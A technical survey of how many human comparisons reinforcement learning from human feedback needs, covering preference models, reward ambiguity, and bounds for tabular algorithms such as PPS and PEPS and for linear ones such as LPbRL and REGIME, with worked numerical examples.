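# How many comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback needs: tabular, linear and general function classes

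## Preference feedback, function classes and what is counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the standard form, the program receives the reward as a number after every action. For many tasks nobody can write down a sensible number, but a person who could not score a summary on a fixed scale can often say which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also known in older papers as preference-based reinforcement learning, learns from such comparisons. Its best-known use is in language models. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model on answers written by people, fit a reward model to human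 comparisons of the model's answers, and then optimise the language model against that reward model.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so theorists study how many a learner needs before its behaviour is provably close to the best available.

### The decision process

The usual starting point is the episodic Markov decision process. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) sets out its standard form. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the learner observes a state s, picks an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state, whose distribution depends only on the current state, the action and the step number. When there are finitely many states and actions, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its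 return is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value. In RLHF the rewards exist, but the learner does not observe them. It sees the states and actions, and it can ask a person to compare two behaviours.

With H = 1, the process becomes a contextual bandit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat language models this way, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. A language model is then a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The response does not affect which prompt comes next, so there are no transitions to learn. When the feedback is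 a comparison of two responses, the problem is called a contextual dueling bandit. Ji, He and Gu (2024) use this form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

### From verdicts to a reward

Most of the theory assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ. The probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

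When two trajectories have equal returns, each is preferred with probability 1/2. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is preferred in 73% of comparisons, and one whose return is higher by 5 is preferred in 99.3%. The logistic curve σ is one example of a link function, which turns a reward difference into a probability of preference.

The randomness in the model helps the learner. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give an example with a judge who never errs. One policy earns a return of 1 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, while another earns 0.01 every time. The first is ten times better on average, but the judge prefers its trajectory in only one comparison out of ten, because the verdict depends only on which return is higher and not on the size of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model the first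 policy wins about 52% of comparisons, since its rare large advantage moves the odds more than its frequent tiny deficit. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function is a step function, as it is for an error-free judge, or if the learner does not know the link function.

Still, the model makes the strong assumption that a single reward function underlies every comparison. This forces preferences to be transitive, so a judge who tends to prefer the first item to the second and the second to the third must also tend to prefer the first to the third. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which people violated transitivity, and they handle such preferences separately, with a game-theoretic definition of the best policy.

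Even when the model holds, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant. Suppose two trajectories have returns 3 and 2. The judge prefers the first with probability σ(1), or 73%. Adding 100 to both returns leaves that probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions. The shift doesn't affect the choice of policy, since it raises the value of every policy equally. With language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, so the unknown constant may also differ from prompt to prompt. Li and Yan note that r(x, a) and r(x, a) + c(x) imply the same preferences. It is therefore meaningless to compare a reward of 4 on one prompt with a reward of 2 on another. The scale of the reward does affect preferences, and doubling both returns in the example would raise the probability from 73% to 88%.

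Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero, and Wang and colleagues do so by measuring every trajectory against one fixed reference trajectory. Xu and colleagues conclude that, because of this ambiguity, classical algorithms that estimate absolute value, such as Q-learning, do not carry over directly.

The standard way to estimate the reward is maximum likelihood. The learner selects the candidate reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If a judge compares the same two trajectories 100 times and prefers the first 73 times, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. In practice each pair usually appears only once, so the learner has to use the structure it assumes in the reward to combine evidence across pairs.

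The precision of the estimate depends on where the comparison falls on the curve. In the example just given, the observed win rate will typically differ from the true one by about 4 percentage points. The curve's slope there is about 0.2, so the estimated difference will typically be off by about 0.2. If the true difference is instead 5, there is about a 50% chance that the better trajectory wins all 100 comparisons, and that result fits a difference of 50 even better than a difference of 5. The curve is nearly flat at that point, so the comparisons give little information about how large the difference is.

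The link constant κ measures this flatness in the worst case. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) defines it as the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over all possible reward differences x, where σ′ is the slope of the curve. For the logistic curve, 1/σ′(x) equals 2 + e^x + e^(−x), so κ is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Wang and colleagues (α), Zhu and colleagues (γ) and Ji and colleagues (κ with a subscript μ) instead use a lower bound on the slope itself, which corresponds to 1/κ, so their guarantees weaken as the constant shrinks rather than as it grows.

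### What people compare, and who chooses the pairs

A person may compare whole trajectories or single actions. A judgment between trajectories depends on the sum of the rewards in each, so the learner has to work out how much each step contributed. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, report that trajectory comparisons are the most common kind and are easy for the judge, who can look at complete attempts and their results. In an action comparison, the judge sees one state and two possible actions. Wang and colleagues take the judgment to reflect the immediate reward of each action, while Zhu and colleagues take it to reflect the best return still attainable after each action, which requires foresight from the judge. But the differences between two actions can then be much smaller than those between whole trajectories, and Zhan,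 Uehara and colleagues (2024) use this in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* to get better bounds. When H = 1, a trajectory contains only one action, so all these versions are the same.

Settings also differ in where the data come from. In online learning, the learner runs its own policies and chooses what to try and what to ask about next. In offline learning, it receives a fixed dataset produced by other policies and cannot add to it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph on the tabular case, attributes the difficulty of online learning to the trade-off between gathering information and using it, and that of offline learning to behaviour the data don't cover. The usual remedy for poor coverage is pessimism, or ranking policies by the worst reward function still consistent with the data. According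 to Li and Yan, most RLHF in practice is offline. Zhan and colleagues take a middle course, in which the learner first collects informative trajectories without human involvement and then sends them all for labelling, so that labellers don't have to wait for a training run.

### Episodes, comparisons and regret

Sample complexity is the number of episodes, or of steps, that a learner needs in the environment to find an ε-optimal policy with high probability. Query complexity is the number of human comparisons it needs. Regret is the total reward lost along the way. If the learner plays policy π_t in episode t, and V* is the best possible value, then

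Regret(T) = (V* − V(π₁)) + … + (V* − V(π_T)).

In RLHF, the learner often plays two policies per round to get a comparison. Pacchiano and colleagues count the average shortfall of the two policies. Ji and colleagues count the shortfall of only one, reasoning that the user keeps the better response and discards the other.

Many theorems bound regret, while a practitioner usually wants to know how much data will yield a good policy. Jin and colleagues describe the standard way to convert a regret bound into an answer. If regret after T episodes is at most C√T, where C collects the dependence on H, S, A and other parameters, then the average shortfall per episode is at most C/√T. A policy picked uniformly at random from the T policies has an expected shortfall equal to that average, and by Markov's inequality the chance that its shortfall exceeds ten times the average is at most one in ten.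 The bound on the average falls to ε once T reaches C²/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of episodes. With C = 10 and returns between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 takes 10,000 episodes and ε = 0.05 takes 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) gives a complete example of converting a regret bound into a number of episodes. Its algorithm has regret of order √(H⁴SAT), where T counts steps rather than episodes, which converts to H⁵SA/ε² episodes; better algorithms now need fewer. By the general formula in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), regret of order C·T^(1−α) converts to (C/ε)^(1/α) episodes, so a T^(2/3) rate requires a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε³. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) includes a version of the conversion for learners that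 play two policies at a time.

The reverse conversion gives a weaker regret bound. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a learner that explores for N episodes to find a policy with error 1/√N, then plays that policy, has regret of up to about N + T/√N over T episodes. The best N is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), worse than √T.

Episodes and comparisons need separate counts, first because they differ in cost. As Xu and colleagues note, trajectories come from running the environment, whereas comparisons come from paid workers. The gap is wide for a language model, since an episode is just a generated response. Ji and colleagues cite the open model zephyr-7b-beta, whose training relied on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The two kinds of data also provide different information, since episodes show how the environment responds to actions and comparisons show what the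 person values. In the main theorem of Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons therefore depends on the structure of the reward and not on the transitions. A regret bound alone can hide how many comparisons a learner uses, because a learner that requests one in every round uses T comparisons however low its regret. Ji and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner skip a comparison when it can already predict the result with enough confidence.

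### Tabular, linear and general classes

How much data the learner needs also depends on its initial assumptions about the reward. These assumptions define a function class, the set of candidate reward functions from which the learner chooses.

A tabular problem has no structure to exploit. A robot on a grid of 100 cells with four moves has 400 state–action pairs, and its reward is a table of 400 unrelated numbers, so learning one entry gives no information about the others. Sample complexity therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of states S and the number of actions A, which is impractical for large problems. In the University of Washington lecture *Linear Function Approximation*, Jamieson puts the number of states in an Atari video game at roughly 1 followed by 60,000 zeros.

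Linear function approximation replaces the table with d known features. Each state–action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a), and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries, r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩, where only the d weights θ are unknown. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The remaining layers compute the fixed features, and only a new last layer is learned. Comparing two responses then also gives information about every other response with related features. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature per state–action pair, so d = SA.

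General function approximation drops the linearity assumption and allows any given class of functions. One example is a neural network reward model in which every weight is trained. The number of parameters is no longer a reliable guide to difficulty, so theorists use other measures of a class's complexity, such as the eluder dimension.

Linear and general results usually assume realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to the class. This holds automatically in the tabular case but can fail for other classes. For example, if the features record only the length and politeness of a response but the judges care about accuracy, no weighted sum of the features matches the judges' reward, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the mismatch. Realizability is also not always sufficient. Jamieson presents a lower bound showing that when a learner assumes only that the optimal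 value function is linear in the features, the number of samples it needs can grow like 2^min(d, H). Learners in that setting can avoid this growth by assuming a stronger condition called completeness, under which the class also contains every function that one step of backward planning produces from its members.

### Reward scales

Authors also differ in how large they allow rewards to be.

| Work | Reward per step | Whole return |
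|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0 to H |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0 to H |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 to 1 | best policy's value at most 1 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 0 to 1 | at most a constant r_max |
| Li and Yan | single step | 0 to r_max |

An error of ε = 0.1 is a tenth of the range if returns lie between 0 and 1, but a thousandth if they lie between 0 and H = 100. Wang and colleagues quote a standard tabular bound for ordinary reinforcement learning of H³SA/ε² episodes, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the same bound becomes HSA/ε². With H = 100 and the same numerical value of ε, the second expression is 10,000 times smaller, although the algorithm is the same.

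In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward scale only changes the units, and a reader can correct for it by rescaling ε. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it also determines how reliably the judge prefers the better trajectory. If whole returns lie between 0 and 1, the best trajectory beats the worst in at most 73% of comparisons. If they range from 0 to 10, the best wins almost every time, and κ rises from about 5 to about 22,000. Two bounds with the same formula but different reward ranges therefore apply to judges of different reliability, as well as using different units.

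## Tabular problems: finding a good policy by comparing trajectories

In a tabular problem, the learner has to find the right action at each state separately. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proved the first finite-time guarantees for this setting, meaning bounds that hold after a stated amount of data and not only in the limit. Their algorithms choose actions by comparing trajectories, without ever estimating a reward. This works only if the policy that wins more comparisons also has the higher value.

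### Circular preferences

With an error-free judge, the two can come apart, as in the earlier example, where a policy worth ten times as much as its rival lost nine comparisons out of ten. By extending this example to three policies, Xu and colleagues get a circle:

| Policy | Return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| Q | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

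Q beats P in 80% of comparisons and R beats Q in 60%, but P beats R in 52%, even though R has the highest value. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which three policies draw a number at random from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, and the higher number wins. All three average 5, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

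A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time, and neither example has one. The usual substitute is the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) notes that when a Condorcet winner exists, it is the unique von Neumann winner. In the table above, the von Neumann winner plays R about 71% of the time, P 24% and Q 5%. Its value is about 0.26, below the 0.3 of R alone, so the von Neumann winner need not be the policy with the most reward.

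Xu and colleagues set this alternative aside because finding a von Neumann winner usually means handling exponentially many policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) avoid this for one class of problems. They assume that preferences compare single state–action pairs, that only long-run average behaviour matters, and that the transitions meet a standard condition. Solving a linear program with SA + S + 1 variables then gives an optimal randomised policy. For 100 states and 4 actions that is 501 variables, where the older formulation has to consider 4^100 policies. The method requires the transitions and preferences to be known already, so the result does not establish how many comparisons a learner needs.

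Xu and colleagues assume that if one policy's value from some state exceeds another's by Δ, the higher-value policy wins a comparison from that state with probability at least 1/2 + C₀Δ, for some fixed constant C₀ > 0. This rules out circular preferences and makes the policy with the highest value a Condorcet winner. They prove that the assumption holds when the preference probability is linear in the difference in return. It also holds when transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory wins with a fixed probability above 1/2.

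When outcomes are random, the policy whose trajectories win most Bradley–Terry comparisons may not have the higher value. Suppose one policy earns 10 in a fifth of its episodes and nothing in the rest, while another always earns 1. The first has twice the value but wins only about 42% of comparisons, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at a difference of 9. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the curve is close to a straight line, and such reversals occur only between policies of similar value.

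### A duel at every state

Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), the simpler of the two algorithms in Xu and colleagues, needs a simulator that can start an episode from any state. At each state it runs a dueling bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks two of K options, receives a noisy verdict on which is better, and finally returns an option that no other beats by more than a small margin. Because the observed win rate over n duels is typically off by about 1/(2√n), distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% takes thousands of duels. In general, accuracy ε takes about K/ε² duels.

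PPS works backwards through the episode:

1. At each state of the last step, it runs duels between the A actions and records the winner.
2. It moves one step back. To compare two actions at a state, it starts the simulator there, plays one action and then follows the policy already recorded for the later steps. It does the same with the other action, and the judge compares the two resulting partial trajectories.
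3. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

The value of an action depends on what the learner does afterwards, so PPS works backwards, choosing later actions before it evaluates earlier ones.

Each duel can be allowed an error of up to ε/H. The gap between the best policy and the recorded one is the sum, over the H steps, of the average loss from taking the recorded action instead of the best one. If the average loss at each step is at most ε/H, the gap is at most ε. Each state therefore needs about A/(ε/H)² = H²A/ε² comparisons, for a total of about H²SA/ε² over all states. Each comparison uses two trajectories of at most H steps, so the number of simulator steps is about H³SA/ε².

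These bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a best value of at most 1 from every state. S counts states across all steps, so the same position at step 3 and at step 4 counts as two states. The dueling algorithm behind the bounds also requires strong stochastic transitivity. This means that among three policies with decreasing values, the preference for the first over the third is at least as strong as the preference for the first over the second and for the second over the third.

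Xu and colleagues also adapt a lower bound from ordinary reinforcement learning, which shows that any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons and HSA/ε² steps on some problems. PPS needs H² times as many of both. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, PPS needs about 4 million comparisons, while the lower bound is about 40,000.

One of the dropped constants, the factor 1/C₀², is large. It appears because detecting a difference in win rate of C₀ε/H takes a number of duels proportional to 1/C₀². For the Bradley–Terry model, C₀ is at most 1/4, the steepest slope of the curve, so this factor multiplies the 4 million by at least 16.

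Xu and colleagues observe that the step count of PPS equals the optimal rate for ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator, but the two rates assume different reward scales. When values are at most 1 in both settings, the ordinary rate falls to HSA/ε², below the PPS rate.

### Reaching the states without a simulator

In most environments, the learner can't start from an arbitrary state and has to reach it by acting. To reach a target state, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) runs EULER, a standard tabular algorithm, to maximise a synthetic reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 for everything else. Whenever an episode arrives at the target, PEPS plays one of the two duelling actions and then follows the policy already recorded for later steps. After two arrivals, it has two partial trajectories for the judge to compare.

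PEPS can ignore every state that no policy reaches with probability at least ε/(2S), since ignoring all of them lowers the value by at most ε/2. For the remaining states, Xu and colleagues give two versions of the algorithm with different sample complexities.

If every duel must reach accuracy ε/H, the number of comparisons stays at H²SA/ε², as with a simulator. But if the learner reaches a state with probability ε/(2S), it needs 2S/ε episodes on average for each visit. The number of steps therefore grows by a factor of S/ε, to H³S²A/ε³ plus a further term discussed below.

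The other version gives each target the same number of episodes, about HSA/ε², and accepts whatever accuracy results. A state with reach probability μ then gets about μHSA/ε² visits, enough to choose an action within roughly ε/√(μHS) of the best. The choice is less accurate at rarely reached states, but those states contribute less to the value, so the weighted errors add up to at most ε. The number of steps falls to H²S²A/ε² plus the same further term, while the number of comparisons rises to HS²A/ε². One factor of S comes from exploring separately for each of the S targets, and the other from the length of each exploration run, which grows with S because the errors at all S states must add up to at most ε. This version needs a dueling algorithm that works without a preset accuracy, which requires another structural condition on preferences. Abdelkareem and colleagues list this dependence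 on the dueling routine among the main limitations of PEPS.

The additional term, S⁴AH³/ε, is the number of steps needed to learn how to reach every target. It counts as a lower-order term because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it is often the larger one. The table gives the figures for the previous example, without constants and logarithms.

| | Comparisons | Steps | Comparisons in example | Steps in example |
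|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| PPS (simulator) | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² | 4 million | 40 million |
| PEPS, fixed accuracy | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε | 4 million | 4 trillion |
| PEPS, fixed episodes | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε | 40 million | 4 trillion |

In the fixed-episode version, the leading term accounts for only 400 million of the 4 trillion steps. It exceeds the other term only when ε is below 1/(S²H), which is 0.00001 here. The proof bounds this version's comparisons by its total number of episodes, but the stated comparison count leaves out the episodes spent learning to reach the targets. A two-phase variant in the appendix avoids this problem by learning to reach the targets before starting the duels.

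Xu and colleagues also tested PEPS on a 4×4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, with budgets of only two to eight episodes per non-terminal state. PEPS found better policies than two earlier methods in both environments. The experiments show that the approach can work on small problems, but they do not test the bounds because they used Q-learning instead of EULER for speed.

### Posterior sampling

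One of those earlier methods already had a guarantee, though only an asymptotic one. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible transitions and another over possible rewards. In each round it draws two complete models from these distributions, computes the best policy for each and runs both. The judge compares the two trajectories, and the algorithm updates its distributions.

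The algorithm also has to work out which actions led to each preference. It counts how often each trajectory visits each state–action pair, then fits the preferences by linear regression on the difference between the two trajectories' counts. The analysis assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 1/2 plus the first trajectory's return minus the second's, so returns can differ by at most 1/2.

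The two policies' total regret after T steps, averaged over the prior, approaches S√(2AT log A). The proof measures how much regret the learner incurs for each unit of information it gains about the best policy. In the limit, one policy's squared regret in each round is at most SA/2 times the information gained. The total information the learner can gain is limited because there are only A^(SH) deterministic policies.

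If this rate applied from the start, it would imply about HS²A/ε² comparisons, which has the same form as the count for the fixed-episode version of PEPS. But the rate applies only once the estimated transitions have converged, and Xu and colleagues point out that this could take time exponential in H. Novoseller and colleagues consider the limit reasonable because the learner observes transitions directly and should learn them much faster than rewards. They note that their guarantee would hold at finite times if the transitions were known.

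*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) later proved a finite-time bound for a related algorithm that also starts from an existing dataset of comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the final policy's shortfall after K online comparisons is of order √(S²AH³/K). If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as before, order HS²A/ε² comparisons are enough for a shortfall of ε under this bound. The guarantee is Bayesian and assumes that the best policy reaches every state with positive probability at every step. The bound shrinks exponentially as the initial dataset grows, so good existing comparisons can replace many of the online ones.

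### Comparing batches of trajectories

All the bounds so far describe the worst case over problems of a given size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives a bound that depends on the specific problem, without assuming that the best action wins single comparisons. The judge in this paper compares two batches of M trajectories by average return and never errs.

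The paper gives an example in which one action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the other always earns 1. The first action has nearly twice the value but wins only 10% of single comparisons. When batches of M trajectories are compared, it wins whenever at least one of its trajectories earns 10, which happens more than half the time once M is at least 7. In the paper's experiment on a problem of this kind, the algorithm chose the wrong policy with M = 2 and M = 4 and the right one with larger batches. In general, a batch size of order D²/Δ² is enough, where returns lie between 0 and D and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other.

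The algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), also works backwards with a duel at each state. It differs from PEPS in that one exploration process covers all the states of a step together, and each duel stops as soon as its winner is clear. It is model-free, meaning that it stores no estimate of the transitions. With batches of the size just given, it finds the exact best policy within about

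SA³H³D²/(Δ²p²) episodes,

where p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach state. Here S counts the states available at each step.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than learning from rewards, apart from factors of A and H. BSAD's bound is linear in S, compared with S² for PEPS, but it also depends on p, which can itself depend on S. If the environment sends the learner to one of S states uniformly at random, p is 1/S and the bound grows as S³. PEPS avoids this because it can ignore states that hardly affect the value, whereas BSAD has to find the best action in every state.

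The comparisons are also harder for the judge. In the running example, with 10 states at each of 10 steps, if D = 1, Δ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, then ignoring constants and logarithms, each batch holds 100 trajectories. The algorithm runs about 6.4 billion episodes and asks for about 32 million verdicts, each comparing two batches, or 200 trajectories in total. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches need not be harder than judging single trajectories as long as the batches are not "unbearably large".

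### Cheaper exploration

The largest figure in the PEPS bounds, the 4 trillion steps, comes from exploration, not preferences. Learning to reach every state is a separate problem, called reward-free exploration, in which the learner first gathers data without any reward and must then find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) reduces the lower-order term in the number of samples this task needs. Earlier methods, like PEPS, run a learning algorithm many times on different artificial rewards and relearn the transitions each time. Ridel and Cohen use a single run in which the artificial reward for a state–action pair falls with each visit, which steers the learner towards the pairs it has visited least.

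With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and S states at each step, their lower-order term is S²AH⁴/ε episodes. In the running example, this term is about 400 million steps instead of 4 trillion, before constants and logarithms. The leading term is S²AH³/ε² episodes if the data must work for every possible reward function, and SAH³/ε² if the reward function comes from a known list of polynomial size.

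They also prove that S²AH³/ε² is the best possible rate when the data must serve every reward function. The proof does not apply to RLHF, where comparisons provide information about one particular reward and the learner needs a good policy only for that reward. The known lower bound for preferences is linear in S, and the reduction of Wang and colleagues to ordinary reinforcement learning already achieves linear dependence. Ridel and Cohen do not study preferences. Using their exploration method in PEPS would require a new proof that the duels are still accurate enough when all states share the same exploration run.

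## Linear rewards learned online

When the reward is linear in d known features, every comparison gives information about the same d weights. The number of comparisons can then depend on d instead of the number of states S, although the learner must still learn how the environment responds to its actions.

### Two plausible policies that differ as much as possible

In 2021 Pacchiano and colleagues proved one of the first regret bounds for trajectory comparisons. They give each trajectory τ a known vector of d features, φ(τ), and assume that its return is ⟨φ(τ), w⟩ for an unknown weight vector w. The features may describe the trajectory as a whole, such as the largest force a robot arm applied, and need not be sums over steps. When they are not, the best policy may depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Both φ(τ) and w have bounded length, so the return is also bounded, and comparison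 outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The value of a policy π is ⟨φ(π), w⟩, where φ(π) is the average feature vector of its trajectories.

A comparison of two trajectories measures w only along the direction in which their features differ, x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂). Suppose a robot arm's trajectories have two features, speed and smoothness. The judge has compared 100 pairs that differ by 1 in speed alone and four pairs that differ by 1 in smoothness alone. The learner keeps an information matrix V, the sum of xxᵀ over all comparisons, which here has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. (The algorithm also adds a multiple of the identity matrix, which this example ignores.) The uncertainty along a direction x is

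‖x‖_{V⁻¹} = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

which is 1/10 for speed and 1/2 for smoothness. The weights that are still consistent with the verdicts form an ellipse around the estimate, five times as long in the smoothness direction as in the speed direction.

With d features, the ellipse becomes a confidence ellipsoid,

{w : ‖w − ŵ‖_V ≤ 2κβ}.

Here ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate, adjusted so that its length stays within the bound, and β grows as √(d log t) after t rounds. With high probability, the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid in every round. The link constant κ widens the ellipsoid when verdicts are uninformative.

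The algorithm, called LPbRL, repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the weights from all the verdicts so far.
2. It keeps every policy that could still be the best. A policy drops out if some other policy has a higher estimated value and the gap is larger than the uncertainty about it.
3. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose average features differ most, measured by ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖_{V⁻¹}.
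4. It runs both policies, asks the judge to compare the two trajectories, and updates V.

The second step is optimistic because it keeps a policy in the set as long as some weights within the uncertainty would make it the best. In the example, a pair that differs by 1 in smoothness is five times as uncertain as a pair that differs by 1 in speed. The algorithm therefore compares the pair that differs in smoothness next, if both policies could still be the best.

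Choosing the most uncertain pair also limits the regret. With high probability the best policy remains a candidate, so the difference between either chosen policy and the best one is no more uncertain than the difference between the two chosen policies. Each round's regret is therefore at most of the order of the ellipsoid's radius, which is of order κ√d, times the uncertainty of the chosen pair. Each comparison also lowers the uncertainty of later comparisons in similar directions, so over T rounds the uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT). Multiplying this sum by the radius gives regret of order κd√T, ignoring logarithms and treating the bounds on the vectors' lengths as constants.

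This bound holds when the learner knows the transitions, and it contains neither S nor A. Pacchiano and colleagues note that linear bandits, the one-step version of the problem with numerical rewards, already have a lower bound of order d√T. The dependence on d and T is therefore close to the best possible.

If the learner doesn't know the transitions, it can't compute φ(π) and has to estimate it from the transitions it has seen. The algorithm then adds a bonus for every state–action pair, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. A policy that passes through rarely visited states stays in the set for longer and is more likely to be chosen. The regret becomes

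κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT),

again without logarithms or length bounds. The new terms contain S and A because the transitions are tabular, even though the reward is linear. LPbRL asks for one comparison in every round, so the number of comparisons now grows with the number of states as well.

### Why nobody can run it efficiently

LPbRL has to search through all policies in its second and third steps. Even the robot on the 100-cell grid has at least 4^100 of them. Ordinary planning avoids such a search by working backwards from the last step. A policy's value is a sum over steps, so the best action in a state at the last step doesn't depend on how the learner reached that state.

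The uncertainty of a pair is not a sum over steps. Suppose there is one feature and two steps, each step adds +1 or −1 to the feature, and the learner wants the total to be as far from zero as possible. The best choice at the second step is then to repeat the first, so it depends on what the learner did earlier. With one feature, the learner could plan twice, once for the largest total and once for the smallest. With d features, the number of directions it would have to check this way grows exponentially with d.

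Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, found the same problem when the learner sees each trajectory's total reward instead of a comparison. Their optimistic algorithm is computationally hard to run even on tabular problems with known transitions. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difficulty to the bonus, because choosing a policy by its bonus means maximising a convex function over all the visit frequencies that policies can produce. Such problems are NP-hard in general.

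A further obstacle is that feedback on whole trajectories doesn't determine the reward of each step, as Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. For example, a two-step trajectory with a return of 1 may have step rewards of 1 and 0, or of 1/2 and 1/2. Algorithms that need the reward of each step therefore don't apply directly, and searching through all reward functions consistent with the feedback can take time exponential in H.

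### Collecting trajectories before asking

The uncertainty ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} depends on the features of the trajectories, not on the verdicts. LPbRL needs verdicts during learning only to discard bad policies, which keeps its regret low. An algorithm judged only on its final policy can therefore choose all its comparisons in advance.

Zhan and colleagues use this in their algorithm REGIME, which works as follows:

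1. The learner explores without any reward until it has a transition model that is accurate, on average, under every policy.
2. Using this model, it plans N pairs of policies one after another. Each time it chooses the pair that is most uncertain given the pairs already planned.
3. It runs every pair once, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
4. People compare all N pairs. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the policy that is best for this reward in its model.

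In statistics, choosing measurements in advance to make an estimate as precise as possible is called experimental design. Because the first three steps don't involve a reward, the learner can reuse the same trajectories to learn a different reward that is linear in the same features. However, the learner keeps running bad policies throughout the exploration, so the guarantee covers only the policy it returns.

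With tabular transitions, the cost of exploring the environment appears only in the first of the two counts:

N_trajectories = (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² and N_comparisons = κ²d²/ε²,

where N_trajectories counts pairs of trajectories. Both leave out constants, logarithms, the horizon and the length bounds. The term S²Ad comes from learning the transitions. Reward-free exploration to accuracy ε′ takes about S²A/ε′² episodes, and REGIME needs ε′ to be of order ε/√d. By the same reckoning, LPbRL needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² of both.

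With S = 100, A = 4, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and returns between 0 and 1 (which makes κ about 5), both algorithms need about 40 million pairs of trajectories. LPbRL needs about 40 million comparisons, while REGIME needs about 260,000. These figures omit constants, logarithms and other factors. The omitted factors are large, so the figures are useful only for comparing the two algorithms. For example, REGIME's full bound on comparisons contains a factor H⁵, which is 100,000 for H = 10.

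The saving also depends on having few features. If there is one feature for each state–action pair, then d = SA = 400, and REGIME's comparisons rise to about 410 million, compared with 2 billion for LPbRL. The d² term becomes S²A², whereas the number of comparisons the tabular algorithm PPS needs is proportional to SA. However, PPS makes stronger assumptions about preferences and uses a simulator.

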